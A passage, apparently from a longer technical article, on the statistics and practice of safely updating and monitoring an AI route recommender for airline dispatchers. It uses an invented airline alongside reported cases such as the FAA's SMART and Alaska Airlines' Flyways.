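| **Old version wrong** | 250 | 250 |

Each of those 150 cases is a **negative flip**. The update fixed 250 cases and broke 150, but the failure rate shows only the net gain of 100. If the 250 fixed routes had wasted a few minutes, and the 150 broken ones now pass too close to storms, the update has made the system more dangerous, but a developer who sees only the fall from 5% to 4% would release it.

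Negative flips can also mislead users who have learned when to trust the software. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

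They tested this with online workers who played a game. Each worker judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was initially right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay to have the right answer computed, which brought the net reward to zero. Always accepting Marvin's advice would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when it was wrong. Its errors followed a pattern they could discover, such as failing on blue squares.

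After 75 objects, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin still failed on the same type of object. For a second group, the update added no new kinds of error; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third, it began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The second group did better than workers who had no update. The third did worse than those workers, even though its version of Marvin was more accurate, because the group had to learn a new pattern of errors.

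The experiment shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be among dispatchers. The game assigned the right answers at random so that no worker could become an expert, whereas dispatchers can judge a storm for themselves. Still, frequent updates would give them little time to learn each version's weaknesses. At the invented airline, a dispatcher who works five days a week sees about 100 recommendations from each weekly version, not many more than the 75 objects the workers judged before the update.

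Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining causes negative flips. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then calculated the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right. This **compatibility score** is 9,350/9,500, or 98.4%, in the table above. In their tests on predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, the score averaged between 40% and 76%, although the second model was always more accurate overall. A weekly update adds far less data than this, so it should cause fewer flips.

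The developer can reduce negative flips by penalising them in training:

*total error = ordinary error + λ × error on cases the old version got right*

A larger *λ* makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In the experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but later gains reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's experience, and the gains vary widely between users. At the invented airline, adapting the penalty to each desk could mean testing 50 separate models every week, which would be hard to justify.

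### Estimating results from old logs

The developer would also like to know how well the new version's routes would turn out before anyone flies them. Off-policy evaluation can estimate this from old logs, using the earlier correction for exposure bias but allowing for what the new version would choose:

*estimated result = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ / pᵢ) × yᵢ*

For each of *N* logged occasions, *yᵢ* is the result, *pᵢ* is the chance that the old version would show the route it did, and *qᵢ* is the chance that the new version would show the same route. A result counts for more when the new version is more likely than the old one to show that route.

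Suppose the log covers 1,000 occasions with a storm over Minnesota. A result counts as 1 if the flight took the route shown and saved at least five minutes, and otherwise as 0. The old version scored 20%. It showed the northern route on only 2% of occasions, chosen at random, but the new version would always show it. The log therefore has about 20 results for the northern route, each weighted by 1/0.02 = 50. If six of them were successes, the estimate for the new version is 50 × 6/1,000, or 30%. With so few results, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If the old version had shown the northern route half the time and 150 of those 500 flights had succeeded, the estimate would still be 30%, but the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

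In **safe policy improvement**, the developer releases a new version only if there is strong evidence that it is at least as good as the old one. Philip Thomas and colleagues published one such method in 2015. It uses part of the log to choose a new policy and the rest to calculate a cautious lower limit on that policy's performance. If the limit is below the required standard, the method returns no new policy. In the Minnesota example, the lower limit from 20 results is 12%, so the developer keeps the old version, which scores 20%. With 500 results, the limit is 26%, and the new version passes.

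Both methods therefore work less well the more an update recommends routes that the old version rarely tried. The problem grows when the software makes several recommendations for the same flight, because the weights multiply. If the old version made each of three successive choices 10% of the time and the new version would always make them, only about one logged flight in 1,000 would have followed all three, and each such flight would have a weight of 1,000.

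A high average result doesn't show that dangerous routes are rare. If none of the 20 flights on the northern route got into trouble, the true rate of trouble could still be as high as about 14%.

### How much a clean record proves

The 3/*n* rule from the comparison of update schedules also shows how much evidence would be enough. If each recommendation has a chance *p* of being dangerous, the chance that none of *n* recommendations is dangerous is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

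*p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 recommendations are dangerous, the invented airline would need to review 300,000 recommendations and find no dangerous ones. That is 300 days of recommendations, or 15,000 hours of review at three minutes each. If reviewers found one dangerous recommendation, the airline would need about 474,000 in total. Reviewing every recommendation from a single week would support only the earlier limit of about 1 in 2,300.

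SMART's early results cover far fewer cases, with 180 reroutes before the national expansion. These saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. Even if none had a bad outcome, they would show only that the rate of bad outcomes was below about 1 in 60. If 1 reroute in 100 were dangerous, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing none in 180.

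The FAA's figures measure savings, and Ryan gives no safety outcomes and doesn't say how many recommendations staff rejected. The average saving of 10 minutes is based on an estimate, since nobody can measure how long a flight would have taken on its original route, and it could include some flights that lost time. According to FedScoop, SMART's purpose is to cut delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety, and controllers still keep aircraft apart. These gaps don't mean that SMART is unsafe, but the published results are too few to show how often its advice is dangerous.

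Officials told Davis that SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded nationwide, but his report doesn't include their results. The lawmakers who objected had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and what standards SMART had to meet before the expansion. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch without answering their questions about testing and training. The controllers' union said it had no part in the system's design, testing or implementation, according to KIOS's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The union's absence is a weakness, even if the FAA consulted individual controllers, because controllers are well placed to notice problems that a forecast misses.

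The 3/*n* rule also assumes the cases are independent. In a week with three storms, the invented airline might make 400 recommendations near them. If flights past the same storm tend to be either all safe or all dangerous, those 400 cases provide little more evidence than three would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for tests that may be linked in this way.

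### When an earlier version's record counts

The airline can't wait 300 days to approve a weekly update, so it has to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions. That is reasonable where the new version behaves as they did. If an update leaves 99% of recommendations unchanged, the old record still applies to those, provided conditions are similar. The new risk comes from the other 1%:

*added risk ≤ share changed × danger rate among the changed cases*

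Replaying a year of logged days would produce 365,000 recommendations, of which 3,650 would have changed. Reviewers could compare the old and new versions of those in about 183 hours. If they found no dangerous changes, the danger rate among changed cases would be below about 1 in 1,200. Since only 1% of recommendations changed, the added risk per recommendation would be below about 1 in 120,000. Reviewing all 365,000 recommendations would support a similar limit on the total risk, but would take a hundred times as long.

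This shortcut depends on reviewers recognising dangerous routes. If they missed half of those routes, the limit would double. The replay also can't reveal congestion that the new routes would cause together. And 183 hours is too long for a weekly schedule but practical for a quarterly one. If 52 updates each added as much as 1 in 120,000, together they would add about 1 in 2,300.

A more general approach uses **Bayesian inference**, which starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone can't demonstrate the very high reliability that some safety-critical software needs, because the tests would take far too long. An assessor must therefore also use other evidence, such as an earlier version's record, and decide how much weight to give it.

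**Conservative Bayesian inference** limits how much the assessor has to assume. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then gives the most pessimistic result across all starting assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the old version's record and the small number of changes make the assessor 90% confident that the new version's danger rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the assessor claims nothing about the other 10%. After a week of 7,000 recommendations with none dangerous, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 8,600, even in the worst case consistent with that initial belief. This limit is nearly four times better than the 1 in 2,300 from the week's data alone. If the assessor were only 50% confident at the start, the limit would be about 1 in 2,300, so a weak initial belief adds almost nothing to the data.

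*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes earlier work that applies the method when evidence suggests that a new system improves on the one it replaces. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case chance that software will keep working without failure. For the assessor who started at 90%, a clean week raises the worst-case chance of another clean week from about 84% to 91%.

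The assessor can't use the method to check whether 90% was justified. A long clean record is good evidence about the old version, but one retraining run can create a fault the old version never had. The assessor needs evidence about the update itself, such as few changed recommendations and few negative flips. Someone also has to renew the safety argument whenever that evidence changes.

### Small losses that add up

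A model can become much less safe over many updates even if each update passes every comparison with its predecessor. Suppose the airline has no fixed limit on how close routes may come to storms, and the model usually leaves 20 miles. If each weekly update cuts that distance by 2%, every update passes a test that allows a 5% loss from the previous version. After 26 weeks, the distance is 20 × 0.98²⁶, or 11.8 miles. A test that allowed a 5% loss from the original model would have failed the third update, when the distance fell to 18.8 miles.

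If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with one much worse than the first. Drug researchers call this **bio-creep**. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that detects disease. They measured each model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved.

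In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but after two updates both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved model over 50 runs of each simulation.

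| Approval policy | Models slowly get worse | Models improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved model allowed a fall of about seven points. Comparing only with the first model prevented most of that fall, but in the second simulation it let the model lose much of its improvement, because later versions only had to match the original. Once the model has improved, the developer should therefore compare each update with both the first model and the best versions approved since.

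The policy in the last row does this. A new model must be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, and a budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Feng and colleagues also designed a version that gains extra budget whenever a new model proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. It performed about as well in these two simulations.

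This caution slowed progress when updates were good. In a simulation where every proposed model was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% with the budgeted policy, 77.1% when each model was compared only with the last approved one, and 79.0% when every update went straight into use.

The policy did worst when the models' ranking changed over time. Bad updates sometimes tested well, and the last approved model had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and studies how to approve updates when it changes. Routing data change with the seasons every year. A model that has become worse at winter routing can still beat its predecessor on every flight in July, so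 the airline should test it on a regression set that covers all seasons.

Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review medical software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. A route recommender that retrains every week would probably need a full review more often, perhaps every three months. The developer would also replace the frozen reference during those reviews if conditions had changed. If the developer could replace it after any successful update, the reference would gradually drift with the model.

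### Passing by luck

A developer who tests enough useless updates will eventually approve one by chance. Suppose each test gives a useless update a 5% chance of passing as an improvement. If the developer tests 52 useless updates in a year and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. On average, between two and three would pass.

The simplest remedy, the **Bonferroni correction**, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 52 tests in a year, each useless update is allowed only about a 0.1% chance of passing, which keeps the chance of approving any useless update that year below 5%. But the developer then needs about two and a half times as much data to have the same chance of recognising a real improvement.

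Using the same test set every week makes the scores less reliable. If a candidate model fails, the developer may adjust it until it passes. Even without any intent to cheat, this gradually fits the model to the quirks of those test cases. The scores keep rising, but the model may be no better on new flights.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit what the developer can learn by reporting only whether each update passed. Even a pass or fail result can influence the next update, so the number of possible test histories doubles each time. Depending on earlier results, the developer might end up running any of 15 different tests over four updates, or any of about 4.5 quadrillion over 52. Applying the Bonferroni correction to all of them would make approval almost impossible.

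They avoid this by reusing an update's share of the error budget in later tests if the update passes. They also account for the similarity between successive models, since two models trained on mostly the same data are likely to make the same mistakes and don't need fully separate corrections. In their experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

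The invented airline could apply the same idea with two regression sets, one open and one hidden. Engineers could use the open set freely while building an update. A separate team would hold the hidden set and report only whether the update passed, plus enough detail about any dangerous route for someone to fix it. Once the engineers have seen that detail, the case belongs in the open set and the team needs a replacement. New snowstorm cases are hard to find in June, so the hidden set should start with more of them than the team expects to use before the next winter.

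## Releasing an update and watching for drift

A hidden regression set tests how an update handles stored situations, but not how it handles live data or how dispatchers respond to it. The airline has to release the update in stages, each covering more flights, to find out.

### Shadow mode

In **shadow mode**, the new version runs on live data alongside the current one, but dispatchers don't see its output. This catches faults that a replay of logged days can miss, because logs are often tidier than live feeds. Suppose the wind forecast reaches the recommender four minutes late every morning. The log contains the complete forecast, so the new version does well in the replay. In shadow mode, it has to plan the 06:00 departures without that forecast, so engineers see the problem before dispatchers do.

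Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how the company tests model updates. Uber runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and retrains many of its models daily or weekly. It first tests each new model on historical data. In shadow mode, the software then logs the old and new models' outputs on the same live inputs and compares them. By 2025 Uber used shadow testing in over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning and planned to reach 100% that year. The automatic version mainly checks whether predictions have shifted, so teams with more complicated needs write their own checks. The delivery company DoorDash tests fraud-detection models in a similar way, a practice Nugman (2022) calls "dark shipping".

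At the invented airline, two weeks of shadow mode would produce 14,000 recommendations. If the update changed 1% of them, reviewers would have 140 pairs of routes to compare, which would take about seven hours. Engineers could also check the unseen routes against weather radar and count how many the fixed-limit checker would have blocked.

Running two versions at once takes extra computing power. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system close to its capacity may disable a verifier to reduce its load. The airline should therefore run the shadow version on separate computers, especially since demand peaks on stormy days, when the checker matters most.

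Shadow mode can't show whether dispatchers would accept the new routes. Like a replay, it also can't show the congestion those routes would cause.

### Canary release

In a **canary release**, the airline gives the new version to a small share of flights first. Uber starts with a small share of traffic and automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross set thresholds. Those thresholds catch software that crashes or slows down. A version that sent aircraft too close to storms could stay within all of them, so a route recommender also needs safety thresholds. The airline could set one for the share of recommendations that dispatchers reject for safety reasons.

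Suppose that share is 1% under the old version, and the airline wants to detect a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of recommendations needed for each version is about:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is 0.01 and *p₂* is 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 2,300 recommendations per version. At the invented airline, a 10% share is 100 recommendations a day, so the canary would take 23 days. By then the developer would have three more weekly updates waiting.

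The old version still handles 900 recommendations a day. Comparing the canary with all of them would cut the wait to between 11 and 16 days, depending on the exact test. Giving the new version half the flights would cut the wait to five days, but would expose five times as many flights to it each day. If the airline ran the canary for only a week at a 10% share, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 3% or more.

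The effects of small updates are harder still to detect. If an update changes 1% of recommendations, the safety-rejection rate can rise by at most one percentage point, even if dispatchers reject every changed route. The canary group would also receive only about one changed recommendation a day. Having experts review the changed routes in shadow mode is a much better test of such an update. A canary is better for catching gross failures, such as explanations disappearing from the dispatcher's screen.

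### Flights that share airspace

The canary arithmetic wrongly treats recommendations for flights that share airspace as independent. The version that plans one flight affects the outcome of another, which statisticians call **interference**. Flyways' advice for one flight depends on the predicted routes of the others, since it scans traffic across the whole system, as Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence* also reports.

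Interference can make a bad update look good. Suppose 20 flights can take either a southern or a northern corridor. Each flight in the southern corridor adds one minute to the delay of every flight there, and each flight in the northern corridor adds two. The old version sends all 20 south, so each is delayed by 20 minutes. In a 10% canary, the new version sends two flights north with a delay of 4 minutes each, while the 18 still going south are delayed by 18 minutes each. The new version appears to save 14 minutes a flight. After full release, all 20 flights go north and each is delayed by 40 minutes, twice as long as under the old version.

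A **switchback test** avoids this by giving every flight the same version on a given day and changing the version from day to day. In the example, the delay would be 40 minutes on the new version's days and 20 on the old version's days, so the airline would see the problem almost at once. The airline should assign the days at random, so that the new version doesn't get all the quiet Saturdays, and switch overnight, when few of its aircraft are in the air.

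The disadvantage is that each day counts as roughly one observation, so a week provides seven observations instead of 7,000. If the average delay varies between days with a standard deviation of six minutes, the airline would need about 140 days on each version to detect a two-minute difference reliably, but only a few days to detect a 20-minute one. A switchback test also exposes every flight to the new version on the test days, so it should come after shadow mode and a canary.

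Switching by region lets the airline compare both versions in the same week. This works best between regions that share little traffic, such as the West Coast and Florida, and less well for a flight from Seattle to New York, which crosses several regions. An airline can switch only its own flights, while the FAA could switch most of the traffic in a region. The FAA started SMART in one region, around Washington, but the savings it announced are based on estimates rather than a comparison with other regions.

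A quarterly release schedule has room for two weeks of shadow mode, about three weeks of canary release and two or three weeks of switching by day before the airline gives the update to every flight. Weekly updates don't leave time for these stages, so they would have to rely mostly on tests before release and alarms afterwards.

### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback puts the previous version back into service, and it needs to be fast. Dispatchers at the invented airline accept about 12 recommendations an hour, so if a rollback took a day, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o, they would accept about 300 more from the faulty version. Uber prepares a fallback plan before each rollout. For a route recommender, the canned routes are a reasonable fallback, still subject to the fixed limits.

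Dispatchers also have to adjust to a rollback. In the earlier example of 10,000 test cases, the update fixed 250 cases and broke 150. Rolling it back repairs the 150 but brings back the 250 old errors, which dispatchers may have stopped looking for. The airline should tell them which kinds of error have returned.

Dispatchers' skills can fade too. In an NPR report, Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, described dispatchers who had made decisions from static displays for 10 or 20 years and now work from a "predictive picture". After several years of using it, they may plan more slowly without it.

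A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some evidence that people can lose skill at a task when they get used to AI help. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of the examinations before and 22% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but it is still a good reason for dispatchers to practise planning without the recommender.

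Five days at full release would also leave 5,000 responses to the faulty version in the log, and a model retrained on them could learn the same fault. Engineers can find these responses if each one carries a version number. Deleting them all would lose the dispatchers' safety rejections, which may be the best record of what went wrong. It would be better to keep those and set the acceptances aside until someone has checked how the flights turned out.

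### Inputs, recommendations and outcomes

After release, changes in the model's inputs are often the earliest warning. Uber found that many severe incidents begin with changes in a model's input data, such as unexpected missing values. Its monitoring software compares live data with the training data. The company claims it now detects within hours problems that once lasted for days, although it gives no figures. An airline could track the age of each forecast, the number of missing feeds and the share of flights in conditions that were rare in training. A change in any of these shows data drift, but the recommendations may still be good.

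Engineers can measure behavioural drift by keeping the frozen reference running permanently in shadow mode and comparing its routes each day with the live version's for the same weather and traffic. In the example where the distance from storms slipped from 40 miles to 25, the comparison would show the full 15-mile gap. The airline should also track how many recommendations each desk receives, how many routes the checker blocks and how much traffic the busiest corridors carry.

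Outcomes matter most, but serious ones are rare. The airline can measure fuel left at landing and distance from storms within hours, but a pattern of unnecessary diversions could take months to show. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies proxies, which are measures available now that stand in for an outcome not yet known. Safety rejections could serve as a proxy in routing, as long as the airline also checks that they still correlate with flight outcomes.

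Bad weather raises the number of safety rejections whichever version of the recommender is running. Lenders have a similar problem when a recession raises defaults on every kind of loan. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) avoids this problem by taking each month's total of bad loans as given and testing whether the model still distinguishes risky loans from safe ones. Suppose a route recommender predicts each route's chance of a safety rejection. On a calm day, dispatchers reject 10 routes, 8 of them from the half the model rated riskier. On a stormy day, they reject 40, including 32 from the riskier half. The total has quadrupled, but the model sorts routes as well as before. If only 20 of the 40 had come from the riskier half, the model's ratings would have been no better than chance.

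### Adding up small excesses

A simple alarm compares each day's count with a threshold, but it can miss a modest rise that lasts. The **CUSUM** method, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)*

*Sₜ* is the running total on day *t*, *xₜ* is that day's count, *μ* is the normal count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise. When the total reaches the alarm level *h*, someone investigates.

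At the invented airline, a normal safety-rejection rate of 1% means 10 rejections a day. Suppose the allowance is 2 and the alarm level is 15. If the count rises to 15 a day, the running total grows by about 3 a day and reaches the alarm level in about five days. Daily counts of 14, 17, 12, 16 and 16 would give totals of 2, 7, 7, 11 and 15, although no single day's count looks alarming. If the counts vary only by chance around 10, a false alarm should occur roughly once every two or three years.

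A lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner but give more false alarms. The allowance also slows the detection of small rises. A rise to 11 a day is smaller than the allowance, so only chance variation would push the total to the alarm level, and this would take about four months on average.

Real counts vary with the weather as well as by chance. A stormy day with 30 safety rejections would add 18 to the total and trigger the alarm immediately. The airline can replace the fixed 10 with the number it expects in that day's weather, based on past storms.

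The airline should not recalculate the baseline after every update. Suppose each weekly version adds half a rejection a day. With the baseline fixed at 10 rejections a day, the alarm would sound by about the seventh week. If the airline reset the baseline to the previous week's average each time, the excess would always be half a rejection, well within the allowance, so the drift would count as normal.

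### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Daily checks on a live model produce false alarms, just as repeated tests of useless updates do. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, a stable model would trigger about 18 in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm limit. The test stayed within this limit when they ran it once, but soon exceeded it when they reran it as data arrived. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because successive checks use mostly the same data.

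**Anytime-valid tests** limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose the claim is that the safety-rejection rate is still 1%, and the airline worries that it has doubled. The score starts at 1. It doubles after each safety rejection and shrinks by about 1% after every other response, through multiplication by 0.98/0.99. If the rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is:

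*0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1*

The score therefore does not grow on average. **Ville's inequality** then guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 100 recommendations with two safety rejections, the score is about 1.5. With six, it is about 25, so the airline would have received an alarm.

If the rate has risen to 2%, the score takes a little over 800 recommendations on average to reach 20. A 10% canary would produce that many in eight or nine days, compared with 23 days for the fixed-size test. Much of the time saved comes from assuming that the normal rate is exactly 1%, so a storm that raised the rate for both versions could set off the alarm even if the update were sound.

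Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a cautious upper limit on the model's original error rate, rather than assuming that rate is known, and a cautious lower limit on its current one. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, so it can ignore changes that do little harm. In one experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised errors beyond the tolerated level, although it was arguably the mildest to human eyes. An airline that retrained its recommender whenever the inputs looked unusual could easily react to the wrong changes.

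When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which is slow to reflect a rise in errors after a long good period. If safety rejections ran at 1% for 20 weeks and then at 2%, the average would take another 20 weeks to reach 1.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe getting round this by starting a new test at every step. If a new test started each day with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, false alarms would be at least 1,000 days apart on average.

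*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a method for monitoring forecasts that come with probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a delay will be under 20 minutes. The method records where each actual result falls within the forecast range and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. In simulations it detected changes about as reliably as the best established methods, but it was much slower when a change affected only part of the data. That is a serious weakness for an airline worried that its model no longer handles winter storms well. The monitor also has to be running before an update goes live, because it detects only changes and would miss an error that was already present when monitoring began.

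Many routes never get a reliable label, because someone has to review them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. In the paper's image test, there was one true label for every 15 predicted ones. Errors passed the safe level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas did so at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) shows how to monitor without true labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that this requires assumptions that are hard to check. An airline should probably pay experts to review at least a few routes every day.

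### Why the acceptance rate is ambiguous

The acceptance rate is easy to measure, but it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the routes. For example, according to the airline's announcement, quoted by Flying, Flyways found a better route for 64% of mainline flights in the 2020 trial, and dispatchers "evaluated and accepted" 32% of its recommendations. Popular Science put the acceptance rate at around 30% and reported that it stayed about the same after regular use began in 2021.

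A later acceptance figure of 23% reportedly comes from Business Insider. Alaska Airlines (2024) listed the article, *How Alaska Airlines used AI to save over 1.2 million gallons of jet fuel*, on its news site on 20 November 2024. This figure may not measure the same thing as earlier ones, so it may not mean that acceptance failed to rise as the airline had expected.

Kahn noted that the trial covered only a small part of the airline's normal schedule. Later figures cover far more flights. *Alaska Airlines Renews Partnership with Air Space Intelligence*, a 2024 company release on PR Newswire, reports that Flyways found possible improvements for 55% of flights. If 23% is the share of recommendations that dispatchers accepted, acceptance fell by nine percentage points. If it is the share of all flights that took a Flyways route, acceptance rose, because dispatchers accepted recommendations for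 42% (23/55) of the flights that had one. It is also unclear whether either figure counts recommendations that nobody opened.

Even if the definitions match, a lower acceptance rate doesn't show that the recommendations got worse. Suppose a recommender makes 1,000 suggestions a day. Dispatchers accept 40% of the 600 with large savings and 15% of the 400 with small savings, which comes to 300 suggestions, or 30%. An update then adds 600 more suggestions with small savings, and dispatchers accept 15% of those too. They now accept 390 of 1,600, or about 24%. The overall rate has fallen, even though dispatchers accept 90 more routes a day and their acceptance rate for each kind of suggestion hasn't changed.

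Fuel savings don't settle the question either. Time reported that Flyways saved 1.6 million gallons over a year. The 2024 release gives just over 1.2 million for 2023, and in 2026 Alaska estimated roughly a million a year. Dispatchers may be using the software less, but there are other explanations. Saleh, the Alaska manager, told Skift (2021) that most airlines would eventually use AI for flight dispatch. As more of them do, they may compete for the same uncrowded routes. Dispatchers may also have learned to plan better routes on their own, leaving less for the software to improve.

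A better alarm would track how often dispatchers reject plans for safety reasons. Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* also reports that Flyways prompts dispatchers to explain each rejection, so the company should be able to count the safety-related ones, but it has not published the results.

### Whether dispatchers still catch bad routes

A falling rejection rate may mean that the routes have improved, or that dispatchers have stopped checking them carefully. **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

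In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got advice without errors, even though both groups had taken a course on using AI. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may have arisen because the first group lost good advice, rather than because they trusted bad advice.

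In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were correct about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% in the least experienced group and 46% in the most experienced.

In a 1994 experiment closer to flight planning, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy had airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. When the tool proposed a poor route, pilots who saw the proposal were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to sketch their own. The tool's proposal influenced how pilots looked at the problem, even though they could explore alternatives.

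Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers in a simulated baggage search missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the invented airline, 1 recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, so each desk sees one about every 50 days.

None of these experiments shows how often airline dispatchers make such errors today. Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first, and Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's operations control, told NPR that it took a while to convince them that Flyways would not "run rogue". Its results then won them over fairly quickly. Their low acceptance rate suggests that they don't approve everything, but it reveals little about how carefully they check the routes they accept.

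The airline can test whether dispatchers notice faulty routes by planting routes with known faults among the real ones. Airport security does the same when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The software must block each planted route before anyone can file it, then immediately tell the dispatcher that it was a test. Routes with the most dangerous faults should be used only in a simulator.

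One planted route per desk per week would give 50 tests a week. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 tests before the fall and 200 after it, or four weeks of each. The airline should count a fault as caught only if the dispatcher gives the right reason. Its dispatchers reject 70% of recommendations, so one who rejected routes at random at that rate would appear to catch 70% of the faults. Some of the planted routes should have faults that a weather map doesn't show, such as an underestimated delay.

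Planted routes also help to explain other alarms. If safety rejections rise, either the recommender or the dispatchers may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the same problem in language-model testing, where one model judges another's answers and the judge may change. It tests the judge separately with a stream of reference items. An anytime-valid test on those items gave false alarms in about 3% of cases where nothing had changed, compared with 67% to 75% for the usual repeated test. A method related to CUSUM avoided most false alarms but missed a subtle shift towards leniency. For an airline, leniency is more dangerous than strictness, because a dispatcher who has become too trusting raises fewer alarms.

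### Who responds to an alarm

Each alarm needs an owner who is on duty and can act without asking the developer's permission. The table gives a possible plan for the invented airline. Its deadlines are short where a faulty version could affect the next departure and longer where someone has to interpret the evidence.

| Alarm | Owner | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather or traffic feed is missing or out of date | Duty engineer | Stop recommendations that depend on it; dispatchers plan by hand | 5 minutes |
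| Someone finds a dangerous route that a dispatcher accepted | Duty operations manager | Warn the crew, check similar flights, and switch to canned routes that pass the fixed limits | Immediately for aircraft in flight; 30 minutes for the switch |
| The checker blocks 6% of the model's routes instead of the usual 2% | Duty engineer | Roll back and keep the logs | 1 hour |
| The CUSUM total for safety rejections reaches 15 | Safety manager | Halt further updates and read the reasons; roll back unless the weather explains the rise | Same day |
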